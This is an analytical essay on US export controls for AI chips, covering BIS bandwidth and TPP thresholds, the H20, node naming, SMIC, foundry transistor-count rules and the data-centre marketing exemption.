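In October 2023, more than a year before V3 came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was removing interconnect bandwidth from the test for restricted chips. It cited public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of how the first rule had worked.

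Removing the condition made the rule stricter, because a chip now needed a licence if its processing performance alone was high enough. The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, and the H800, with 15,832, both fell under the rule immediately. An administration official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called the new test a "bright line restriction". Lenovo had listed its A800 products as withdrawn by 26 October, nine days after the announcement.

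The change seems to have confused even the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090", but the revised limits in the same document contain only TPP and performance density.

Links may still be worth limiting, though BIS was right that 600 GB/s was a poor limit as one of two conditions a chip had to meet to be controlled. To work within that limit, DeepSeek gave up 15% of its computing blocks and a standard way of splitting a model, and it needed engineers good enough to write DualPipe. A less skilled company, or one training a conventional model rather than a mixture of experts, would probably have lost more. A cap of 100 GB/s would also have hurt training far more than one of 600 GB/s.

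BIS could have kept the transfer rate as a separate trigger, so that a chip above either limit needed a licence. Instead it dropped the transfer rate limit, which let vendors put links of any speed on chips with a low TPP. NVIDIA gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s of NVLink, more than twice what the H800 had. Link speed matters here because matching one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, and those chips have to exchange data that a single H100 would keep to itself. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining weaker chips, and a limit on links would have supported it.

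### The H20 and its memory

The H20's TPP is only 15% of the H100's, and its density is low enough to fall outside the 2023 tiers. Its memory is larger and faster than the H100's, with 96 GB instead of 80 GB and a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s instead of 3,350 GB/s.

The roofline gives an upper limit on how fast each chip can serve one user. The table uses the same 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits, a prompt of 4,000 tokens and a reply of 500. It ignores the time a chip spends rereading the stored conversation.

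| Chip | 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Time to read the prompt | Reply speed (tokens per second) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3,350 | 0.3 s | 48 | 10.7 s |
| H20 | 296 | 4,000 | 1.9 s | 57 | 10.6 s |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4,800 | 0.3 s | 69 | 7.6 s |
| MI325X | 2,600 | 6,000 | 0.2 s | 86 | 6.0 s |

The H20 takes over six times as long as the H100 to process the prompt, but it generates the reply faster and finishes slightly sooner. A rule that cut the chip's arithmetic speed by 85% did not lengthen this user's wait. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, likewise described the H20 as weaker for training but suitable for running models.

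Which chip is faster depends heavily on the task. With a 100,000-token prompt, such as a long document or a large piece of software, the H100 would need at least 7 seconds to start replying and the H20 at least 47. The H20 also loses its advantage when it serves many people at once. At about 37 users, its arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and beyond about 44 the H100 is faster, provided it has enough memory for their conversations.

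A customer can work around the H20's slow prompt processing by using different chips to read prompts and to write replies. DeepSeek already separates the two jobs. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), it runs V3 and its successor R1 on groups of 32 H800s for reading prompts and groups of 144 for writing replies. A company with a few fast chips and many H20s could use the fast chips for prompts and the H20s for replies, and the H20s' low TPP would then hardly matter.

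The 144-chip groups also show why links matter for text generation, at least with mixture-of-experts models. Spreading the experts over more chips increases the traffic between them but leaves each chip fewer weights to read for every token, so the group in effect pools its memory bandwidth. Fast links can therefore make up for slow memory, and anyone setting a limit on memory alone has to take this into account.

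### From HBM to the H20 letters

BIS first limited memory bandwidth in December 2024, starting with the memory itself rather than the processor. Since then, sending HBM to China has required a licence if the stack delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. Each of the H100's five memory stacks delivers 670 GB/s from roughly 100 square millimetres, which is more than three times the limit.

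The limit is hard to design around because a memory maker could comply only by making the product much worse. Five stacks slowed to just under 200 GB/s each would give a processor about 1,000 GB/s, less than a third of the H100's figure. The obvious substitute is graphics memory (GDDR), which falls well below the limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre because it spreads its bandwidth over more and larger chips. But it is slower, and only a limited number of the chips fit around a processor.

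The control targeted Chinese companies that make their own AI chips and need to buy HBM for them. It did not cover HBM that a vendor had already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese customer who couldn't buy HBM stacks could still buy an H20 containing the same kind of memory.

That ended on 9 April 2025, when the government told NVIDIA to get a licence for sales to China of the H20 and any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof" (NVIDIA, 2025). The word "or" corrects the mistake of 2022, because a vendor can no longer avoid the requirement by cutting only one of the two. Including combinations also stops a vendor from avoiding it by cutting both a little or trading one against the other. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

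The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That is a better argument for limiting bandwidth between chips than bandwidth to memory, since a supercomputer's processors have to work together.

A limit defined by reference to one company's product is hard for other companies to apply. Competitors can't work out the exact bandwidth limit from a letter sent to that company, or from the H20's specifications alone. In August 2025, press reports described a new NVIDIA chip for China, the RTX 6000D, which used GDDR memory with a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. The reports put the limit at 1,400 GB/s. If both numbers are right, NVIDIA had designed a chip to the new threshold within months, but this time it had to give up 65% of the H20's memory bandwidth.

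Because of the letters, NVIDIA first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for H20 chips and orders it could no longer use. NVIDIA (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter and H20 sales of $4.6 billion, about a tenth of its revenue.

According to Fortune (2025), the government reversed its position in July and began issuing H20 licences for approved Chinese buyers. In August it announced that NVIDIA and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) linked the reversal to a trade truce with China. The chip had not changed, and the decision to license it came from trade policy rather than from any finding that its memory was less useful than officials had thought in April.

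NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in late August that the government had still not published a regulation setting out the 15% payment. A few Chinese customers had licences, but NVIDIA had recorded no H20 revenue from China that quarter.

### What the January 2026 definitions cover

Under the January 2026 rule, a chip can get an individual review only if its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s and its TPP is below 21,000, so lowering one doesn't help if the other is too high.

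DRAM, the ordinary type of main memory, includes both HBM and GDDR. The DRAM bandwidth limit is 8% above the MI325X's 6,000 GB/s and 35% above the H200's 4,800 GB/s. The exporter must also declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in its package, but the Bureau of Industry and Security sets no maximum for either.

The definitions divide all of a chip's data traffic into these categories:

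- Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate between the chip and its DRAM, whether or not the DRAM is in the same package.
- Interconnect bandwidth is the rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, counting both directions, but excluding traffic to other chips in the same package.
- DRAM that the chip reaches remotely over an interconnect doesn't count towards the first total if its bandwidth is already in the second.
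- Any other DRAM bandwidth counts towards the first total, wherever the memory is and however the chip reaches it.

The last two clauses prevent a vendor from leaving a DRAM link out of both totals. In AMD's MI325X, for example, the computing dies sit on top of other dies, and the memory connects to those lower dies. A vendor might have argued that such a processor has no direct link to DRAM, but the words "however those circuits are accessed" rule out that argument. A vendor can't call in-package memory an interconnect either, because traffic within the package is excluded from the interconnect total and so counts toward the memory total.

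The weakness is that only one of the two totals has a cap. Here is how some possible redesigns would fare:

| Redesign | Counts as total DRAM bandwidth? | Counts as interconnect bandwidth? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace HBM with GDDR outside the package | Yes | No | Blocked above 6,500 GB/s |
| Put another die between the processor and its HBM | Yes | No | Blocked above 6,500 GB/s |
| Add DRAM in a separate unit, reached over a chip-to-chip link | No | Yes | Open |
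| Keep the model in SRAM on the processor | No | No | Open |
| Add faster links to other chips | No | Yes | Open |
| Fit more, slower DRAM | Only its speed | No | Open |

Remote DRAM is a limited loophole for now. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, or 900 GB/s in each direction. A chip with 6,499 GB/s of bandwidth to its own memory that also read from a remote unit at 900 GB/s would have 14% more memory bandwidth than the limit appears to allow. Such a design is plausible because NVIDIA already sells products that join a GPU to its Grace processor and let the GPU use the processor's memory. The loophole will grow as links get faster. BIS could close it by also counting remote DRAM towards the cap.

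SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die, is a bigger gap. The American company Groq makes a chip for running models that holds the weights entirely in SRAM. It reads that memory at up to 80,000 GB/s, about twelve times the limit, but its total DRAM bandwidth is zero. Each chip has only 230 megabytes of SRAM, so the 70-billion-weight model would need more than 300 of them. Such a system depends on the links between its chips, which the rule doesn't cap. BIS can't simply extend the bandwidth limit to SRAM, because every processor has small, extremely fast SRAM caches. It would have to limit the amount of SRAM, or limit SRAM bandwidth only above a certain memory size.

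The lack of a cap on the bandwidth of links between chips also weakens the limit on bandwidth to ordinary memory. Two chips at 6,000 GB/s each can share a model, as DeepSeek's 144 chips do, and together read its weights at 12,000 GB/s. This works better with faster links, so a cap on interconnect bandwidth would make the pooling less efficient, though it wouldn't prevent it. BIS already collects the figure it would need for such a cap.

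If BIS did add that cap, the exclusion for traffic within a package would become important, because a vendor could join two processors in one package with a very fast link that doesn't count towards any limit. The TPP and memory limits would still constrain the vendor as long as BIS applies them to the package's total. The new definitions refer to "other ICs on the same package", which implies that a package can hold several integrated circuits, so an exporter could try to have the limits applied to each one separately. However, the limits apply to "commodities", and the commodity a vendor sells is the whole package.

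The definitions also have no equivalent of "programmable to have". A vendor could run a chip's memory at 6,400 GB/s, get a licence, and then raise the speed past the limit with a firmware update. The applicant has to explain earlier changes to the specifications, but the rule contains nothing about changes made after the sale.

The best chip the limits allow is noticeably better than the ones BIS had in mind. With a TPP just under 21,000 and 6,499 GB/s of memory bandwidth, it could generate about 93 tokens a second in the earlier example, compared with 69 for the H200. The memory bandwidth limit should go out of date more slowly than a TPP limit, though, because memory bandwidth grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data.

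A vendor would struggle to build that chip for China alone. The rule caps the TPP shipped to China and Macau at half of American shipments of the same product, and a chip sold only in China has no American shipments. Giving the chip the same name as a similar model sold in America would not let the vendor count that model's sales, because BIS identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. To design to these thresholds, a vendor therefore has to make a chip that Americans will buy in twice the quantity, even though they can buy something faster.

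## Process node names and transistor counts

TPP, performance density and bandwidth all describe a finished chip. The United States also wants to stop China from manufacturing advanced chips, so BIS restricts what exporters can sell to advanced chip factories. It identifies those factories by process node, a label the industry already used. Since January 2025, BIS has also used the node to help determine when a foundry, a company that manufactures chips other firms design, can rely on a customer's statement about a chip's performance.

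Most of the important parts of a "7 nm" transistor are much larger than 7 nm, so the name is not a measurement an inspector could check.

### What the number used to measure

A transistor's gate switches the current between two other electrodes on and off, and the gate length is the distance that current has to cross. In *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), the IEEE Spectrum journalist Moore (not Gordon Moore of Moore's law) explains that this length was once about the same as the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire on the chip to the start of the next. Through the 1970s and 1980s the two were close enough that one number could stand for both, and that number became the name of the node.

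Manufacturers made these features about 30% smaller with each generation. A rectangle with both sides cut to 0.7 of their length has 0.49 of the area, so each new node fitted about twice as many transistors into the same space.

Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers began shortening gates faster than everything else because a shorter gate makes a faster switch. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Then heat limited further gains, and engineers found ways to speed up transistors without making the gates much shorter. By 2011 Intel's 22 nm process had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch and 8 nm wide fins, which are the raised ridges of silicon in a non-planar transistor. Paolo Gargini, the Intel veteran who chairs the industry's technology roadmap, told Moore that the node number had "by then absolutely no meaning".

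The names kept shrinking on schedule anyway. Repeatedly multiplying 130 by 0.7 gives roughly 91, 64, 45, 31, 22, 15, 11, 7.5 and 5. The industry's names were 90, 65, 45, 32, 22, 16 or 14, 10, 7 and 5. In 2001, someone who knew nothing about chips could have used this arithmetic to predict nearly every node name of the next two decades.

### One name, very different chips

Each company chooses its own node names, so two processes with the same name can differ widely. The table compares five processes from the three companies that still make leading-edge logic chips. Gate pitch is the smallest distance from one gate to the next, and metal pitch is the same measurement for wires. The numbers come from company announcements and analysts' estimates, and published values vary by a few nanometres.

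| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Transistors per mm² (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 10 nm | 68 | 48 | 52 |
| TSMC 10 nm | 66 | 44 | 53 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 57 | 40 | 91 |
| Samsung 7 nm | 54 | 36 | 95 |
| Intel 10 nm | 54 | 36 | 101 |

Intel's 10 nm process fit almost twice as many transistors per square millimeter as TSMC's and Samsung's 10 nm processes, and slightly more than their 7 nm processes. Customers who compared only the names would have thought Intel's process was a generation behind the 7 nm ones.

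In July 2021 Intel renamed the latest version of its 10 nm process, "10 nm Enhanced SuperFin", to Intel 7, and the 7 nm process it was developing to Intel 4. Intel did improve the transistors in Intel 7, promising 10 to 15% more performance at the same power, but the pitches did not change. This was relabelling, though the new label was arguably more accurate.

If a government had written a rule for "7 nm or below" in 2020, Intel would have brought its factories under it with a press release. Companies prefer smaller node names for marketing, so a rule that relies on those names will tend to cover too much. But once the rule starts to cost a company money, the company has a reason to pick a larger number, or no number at all.

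### Better measures that nobody adopted

Engineers have proposed several replacements, and all of them would give a regulator more information than the name does. In 2017 Mark Bohr of Intel put forward the best-known one, which WikiChip, an online encyclopaedia of chip technology, describes as a revival of older measures that had fallen out of use. It averages the density of two common circuits, a small one and a large one:

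density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / its area)

A NAND gate is a logic circuit with four transistors, and a scan flip-flop is a much larger one that stores a single bit. The weights reflect the shares of small and large cells in a typical design. On Intel's 10 nm process, a NAND gate measures 162 by 272 nm, which gives about 91 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop is denser, which raises the weighted average to the 101 million in the table.

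A foundry offers several versions of its logic cells on each process, and the faster versions take up more room. Intel's densest cells gave 101 million transistors per square millimetre, and its fastest gave about 67 million. A company can therefore quote an accurate figure for the densest cells when it wants a high number, or for the fastest cells when it wants to stay under a limit.

Bohr's proposal also suited Intel, whose 10 nm process was late but very dense. An analyst at SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, thought the metric was technically fair but doubted that outsiders would get the data for new processes unless all four leading manufacturers at the time adopted it. The analyst suggested that Intel ask a neutral body such as the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, to standardize it.

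Gargini's roadmap group proposed labels based on physical dimensions. Its label for 5 nm chips was G48M36T1, for a 48 nm gate pitch, a 36 nm metal pitch and one tier of transistors. This is the easiest of the proposals to check, since anyone with a good electron microscope can cut through a chip and measure the pitches. But density also depends on cell height. Samsung's 5 nm process kept the pitches of its 7 nm process, so both would have had the same label, but it fitted in about a third more transistors, largely by using shorter cells. Gargini also expected the pitches to stop shrinking around 2029, after which only the number of tiers would change.

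A group of academics that included several inventors of the modern transistor tried to describe a whole computer. Their metric gives separate densities for logic transistors, main memory cells, and the connections between logic and memory. Of all the proposals, it is the most relevant to export rules because it includes the memory connections that a TPP limit leaves out.

The group left open how to measure logic density, the first of the three numbers, and the choice greatly affects the result. Moore reported in *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* that a system using the best available technology would score 38 million logic transistors, 383 million memory cells and 12,000 connections per square millimetre. *The Node Is Nonsense* gives 260 million, 200 million and 12,000 for the same kind of system, so its logic figure is almost seven times as high. The high logic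 figures come from SRAM, which packs transistors far more tightly than ordinary logic does. TSMC's 5 nm process reached 286 million transistors per square millimetre in an SRAM test array.

None of these measures replaced the names. Switching would have required TSMC, Samsung and Intel to agree on a ranking that at least one of them was bound to dislike. Customers weren't pressing for it either, because they choose a process by its speed, power use and cost as well as its density. Gregg Bartlett of GlobalFoundries, a manufacturer that had given up on 7 nm, told Moore that most of the industry didn't need a new metric. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, thought no single number could measure how good a node is, but would have accepted an imperfect metric as "more useful than the current node branding". The roadmap organisation seems to have found all this exasperating,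 since IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) titles one figure "Industry unrealistic node nomenclature".

### How BIS defines an advanced chip

BIS restricts equipment sales, and the work Americans may do, for factories that make "advanced-node integrated circuits". The definition of that term in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, as of August 2026, mostly avoids node names:

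| Type of chip | Advanced if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors; or a node of 16/14 nm or less |
| NAND (the memory in solid-state drives) | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM (main memory) | Memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres; or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre; or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

BIS also amended this part of the regulations in November 2026, but its summary of that rule mentions no change to the definition.

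For logic chips, the limit relies mainly on the non-planar test. A microscope can show whether a transistor has a raised channel, whatever the factory calls its process. Avoiding the test means going back to flat transistors, which leak too much current at small sizes. A company that wants to make AI chips would lose real capability by doing so, which makes this one of the few limits where gaming hurts the manufacturer about as much as obeying.

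The node name matters only for flat transistors. Some manufacturers build these on a thin insulating layer, which reduces leakage, and sell the processes under names such as 22 nm and 18 nm. A process called 18 nm is outside the definition, but it would be inside if it were called 16 nm. BIS tries to fix the meaning of node names by referring to a chart of node ranges in the 2016 edition of the industry roadmap. This keeps the meaning from changing when companies rename their processes, but an inspector can't use a chart of industry labels to determine which label a particular factory's process deserves. The practical risk is small, since nobody is likely to build a competitive AI chip on such a process.

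Another US regulation still treats the node name as a gate length. The version in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, defines older logic chips for the purposes of factory subsidies as the "28-nanometer generation or older", and explains that this means a gate length of 28 nm or more for a planar transistor. A 28 nm process with 26 nm gates would fit the quoted phrase but fail the gate-length test. BIS's definition avoids this conflict because it doesn't define the name as a length.

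A rule based on physical dimensions still depends on which numbers the regulator chooses, as BIS found with DRAM. In October 2022 it defined advanced DRAM as having a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, but "18 nm" had also become a product name. In December 2024 BIS replaced that definition with the values the roadmap gives for 18 nm DRAM, a cell area of 0.0019 square micrometres and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

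The cell size follows from a rule of thumb that a DRAM cell takes up six squares, each as wide as the half-pitch. For a half-pitch of 18 nm, that gives 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.00194 square micrometres. Factories were not making cells that small. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the roadmap's definition came from a theoretical model and missed DRAM that the industry sold as 18 nm. It raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20. By the same rule of thumb, a cell at the new limit has a half-pitch of about 21 nm.

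So for six weeks, a DRAM factory that called itself advanced could have fallen outside the US legal definition without trying to. BIS could have avoided this by measuring a few chips on sale before writing the limit. The new text also has a separate test for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the stacked dies in HBM, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by making HBM from slightly larger cells.

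The layer count for NAND is also ambiguous, because manufacturers build extra layers that store no data and BIS does not specify in the definition whether these count. A manufacturer whose chip has 120 working layers and 10 extra ones could claim either 120 or 130.

### SMIC's process without a number

SMIC, China's largest foundry, is the best test of how informative node names are. In 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined a Bitcoin-mining processor and found that SMIC had made it on a process in the same class as TSMC's 7 nm. A year later TechInsights found that a chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone was made on a second version of the process.

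SMIC had never announced a 7 nm process. It called the two versions N+1 and N+2, meaning one and two steps beyond its 14 nm process, so a rule that relied on the company's literature to identify 7 nm processes would have missed both. But in early 2020 one of its chief executives told investors that N+1 would cut the area of logic circuits by about 63% compared with 14 nm, which means 2.7 times the density. Processes in the 16/14 nm class from the big foundries have about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, so N+1 would have about 80 million, not far below the density of TSMC's 7 nm process.

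SMIC's 7 nm chips surprised many people because the company had no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns with 13.5 nm light. ASML is the only manufacturer of these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead used the previous generation of machines, which use 193 nm light, and printed the finest patterns in several passes. TSMC had also used 193 nm light for its first 7 nm chips in 2018, as had Intel for the process it later renamed Intel 7. People who believed that 7 nm required EUV were treating the node name as a description of the equipment.

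A node name also doesn't show how many working chips a factory gets from each wafer or what they cost, which is what governments most wanted to know about SMIC. Extra passes take time, and each one could ruin the wafer. Press reports in early 2024 put SMIC's prices for its most advanced processes 40 to 50% above TSMC's, with a much smaller share of working dies. The Commerce Secretary told Congress in September 2023 that the United States had no evidence SMIC could make 7 nm chips at scale, which is consistent with SMIC having a 7 nm-class process but making very few chips.

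The BIS definition covered SMIC's N+2 chips whether or not they were "really" 7 nm, because they have non-planar transistors, as did the 14 nm chips before them. But the definition could not keep equipment from being used to make such chips. The 193 nm machines that SMIC used are also the normal tools for making 28 nm chips, which are outside the definition, so a Chinese factory's order for a 28 nm line would look the same as an order for a line making covered chips.

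### The Huawei dies and the foundry rule

A Chinese company that doesn't want to rely on SMIC can try to order from TSMC. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of US restrictions, but in October 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made.

TSMC traced matching dies to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List, a list of companies that need a licence to receive US technology. It isn't publicly known what performance figures, if any, Sophgo gave TSMC for the chip.

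TSMC did have some guidance, because in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer said about its performance. But a foundry makes the logic die and another company often adds the HBM later, so the foundry may never see the two together. A chip can also exceed the limits with fewer than 50 billion transistors. NVIDIA's A100 has 54 billion and a TPP of 4,992. An 8% smaller version of the same design would have just under 50 billion transistors and a TPP of about 4,600. That is below the 4,800 limit, but the chip would still need a licence because its performance density would still be about 6.04.

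The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. BIS does not name Sophgo in it, but writes that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical". A foundry or packaging company must now presume that any logic chip with non-planar transistors, or from a 16/14 nm node or below, is a data-centre chip controlled under 3A090. Someone has to vouch for the chip to overcome the presumption. As first written, the rule accepted three kinds of evidence:

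| Who vouches | What they state |
|---|---|
| A chip designer that BIS has approved, or that qualifies as "authorized" | The chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it is outside the controlled range |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| A packaging company on BIS's approved list | The same |

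If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, presumably because ordinary processors keep growing. The initial lists had 33 designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 packaging companies. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries could be authorised without being listed if they gave the foundry information about themselves for its quarterly reports to BIS. Since April 2026 they have also had to apply for approval, and the authorisation lapses 180 days after they apply. Companies with headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country can't join either list, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

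BIS explained that it wanted metrics other people could verify. The foundry knows which process it used, but it can't easily tell from a design file how fast the chip will run, and its contract with the customer may forbid it to analyse the file at all. The node is much more useful here than in a rule about SMIC, because the company reporting it is not the company trying to hide the chip. The foundry wants the customer's business, but it gains less from lying than the designer does and has far more to lose.

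Packaging matters because a designer can split a processor into pieces. For example, a customer could order dies with 28 billion transistors each and have them shipped to a packaging company the foundry has never dealt with. That company could put two of the dies in one package with HBM, for a total of 56 billion transistors. BIS therefore counts the transistors in the finished package and accepts the count only from a packager it trusts. Because the count is per package, two separate packages on one board would each pass.

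### How a count can come out too low

BIS lets foundries and packagers calculate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. In close cases, they can instead use standard design software to estimate the count from the GDS file, which contains the shapes of every layer of the chip.

BIS treats density times die area as a cautious estimate that will usually be too high, and for most chips it is. At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, the A100's 826 square millimetres would hold 75 billion, but the chip has 54 billion. However, BIS doesn't specify which kind of circuit the density should describe, so how to measure a node is still open to argument. For a mix of standard cells on TSMC's 5 nm process, analysts estimate about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, so a 200-square-millimetre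 die would have 28 billion and pass. At the SRAM density of 286 million, the same die would have 57 billion and fail.

The difference matters because some AI chips, such as Groq's, consist largely of SRAM. A foundry using the cell-mix figure for such a chip could follow the instructions and still understate the transistor count by a wide margin. BIS could prevent this by requiring foundries to use the density of the densest circuit the process can make.

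A packager could also falsely lower the transistor count by leaving a die out of the total. A designer could do so by supplying a design file that doesn't match the chip, but this would be hard because the foundry makes the chip from that file. A designer could legally lower the count by moving circuits onto a die with planar transistors from a 22 or 28 nm process, which BIS leaves out of the count. This works for input and output circuits and, less well, for memory.

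The bigger problem is that a powerful chip can have a low transistor count even when the count is honest. BIS wants to know TPP, and the number of transistors per unit of TPP varies a lot between designs. The A100 has a TPP of about 92 per billion transistors, and the H100 has 198. Three-eighths of an H100 would have 30 billion transistors and a TPP of about 5,900, well over the TPP limit of 4,800. BIS wrote that a chip below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of the orders foundries usually get, most of which are for phones, cars and laptops. But it isn't true of orders from customers who know the rule and design chips to stay under the transistor limit.

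A chip above the 3A090 limits is still controlled even if its transistor count is low. But a low count lets the foundry ship the chip in good faith, so a designer who intends to lie about TPP would keep the count below 30 billion. This is much easier than meeting the density limits, because the transistor limit restricts the chip's size and not how the designer uses the transistors. A designer could shrink the caches and fill the space with low-precision arithmetic units without exceeding it. The transistor limit will rise for chips without HBM, and designers keep getting more TPP out of each transistor, so chips that stay under it will probably be able to exceed the 3A090 limits by a wider margin.

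The wording has problems too. The higher limits apply to exports completed "in 2027" and "in 2029 or thereafter", so, read literally, the limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027, falls back to 30 billion in 2028 and rises to 40 billion in 2029. In another paragraph, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have written "below" where it meant "above", so that foundries are told to presume that chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors are controlled. The explanation at the front of the rule states this correctly. BIS left both errors in when it reprinted the whole entry in February 2025 to correct a different mistake. Foundries presumably follow the evident intention, but a company accused of breaking the rule could cite these errors in its defense.

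The approved-designer route has no transistor limit, and it depends on who counts as the designer. The January 2025 BIS rule added five definitions to the regulations, but "designer" isn't one of them. This could matter when an approved designer works on another company's chip, as Qualcomm is to do in helping ByteDance mass-produce a chip that ByteDance designed. The presumption would no longer apply if Qualcomm could attest to the chip's TPP as its designer, but if ByteDance is the designer, it can't make that attestation.

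In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut back the evidence it permits for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the routes that remain open depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. 이 (2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*) reported in South Korea's Electronic Times that BIS had sharply reduced the approved-packager route, which foundries used to process orders from third-country designers quickly. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies abroad, and Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms may lose business as a result.

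For those designers, BIS has in effect decided that a transistor count from a trusted packager is not enough and that it needs to know who the designer is. Finding out who is behind a shell company can be as hard as checking a design file, but a licence application at least lets BIS examine both.

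## Rules that depend on how a chip is marketed

BIS no longer lets a foundry rely on a customer's description of a chip, but BIS itself still relies on vendors to describe their own products. Some of the limits in ECCN 3A090 apply only to data-centre chips, and whether a chip counts as one depends on how the seller designed and advertised it.

### The data-centre test

The entry exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. Either design or marketing is enough to lose the exemption, so a vendor that advertised a gaming chip to cloud companies would bring it under the stricter limits. For exports to China, the test makes this difference:

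| TPP | Data-centre chip | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | No control under this entry | No control under this entry |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | Licence, notification or nothing, depending on performance density | No control under this entry |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Notification, or a licence if BIS asks for one |

The notification route has no technical ceiling for non-data-centre chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes only upper-tier data-centre items, so a gaming chip with a TPP of 50,000 could in principle use the route, although BIS could still require a licence.

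The Commerce Department presented the exemption as a way to avoid restricting chips for laptops, phones and games. Commenters on the 2022 rule had complained that it affected tens of millions of items and that foreign products would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it wanted the controls to be "as focused as possible".

Without the exemption, the 2023 rule would have covered a lot of ordinary gaming hardware. NVIDIA's RTX 5070, which launched at $549, has a TPP of about 1,975 and a die area of 263 square millimetres. Its performance density is therefore 7.5, well above the 5.92 at which a data-centre chip needs a licence. Gaming cards are this dense because they also have Tensor Cores, which sharpen images and generate extra frames.

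The notification route is much less useful for expensive gaming cards than it looks. *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows only one end user per notification and bars distributors from being a party to it, but gaming cards mostly reach buyers through distributors and shops. A cloud company that orders ten thousand cards directly from the vendor would not have this problem, although BIS has the most reason to worry about that kind of buyer.

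### The seller's own description

An exporter that uses the notification route has to file the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet or other document showing how the company designed and marketed it. The seller writes that document, and below a TPP of 4,800 it doesn't have to file it, because it can decide for itself that the exemption applies.

The test depends on where customers will use a chip, not what they will do with it. A vendor can therefore advertise a card for AI as long as it advertises the card for desktop use. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) describes a new NVIDIA card meant for heavy AI workloads and simulations, whose full name ends in "Workstation Edition". A workstation is a powerful desktop computer for professionals such as engineers and film editors, so the card is neither a gaming product nor, by NVIDIA's description,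 a data-centre product. The rule's wording exempts any chip marketed for use outside data centres, although BIS set out to exempt consumer products.

Licence terms also support a seller's claim that a chip is not marketed for data centres. Since the end of 2017, NVIDIA's licence for its GeForce gaming drivers has stated that the software is "not licensed for datacenter deployment", with an exception for blockchain processing. NVIDIA explained at the time that it had not designed the cards for constant use in crowded racks. It also had a commercial reason, because data-centre customers were buying gaming cards instead of much more expensive professional ones. The clause predates the chip controls by almost five years, but it is now evidence of how NVIDIA markets GeForce cards. It does little to stop a Chinese company from using the cards in a data centre, because NVIDIA would have to find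 out and sue.

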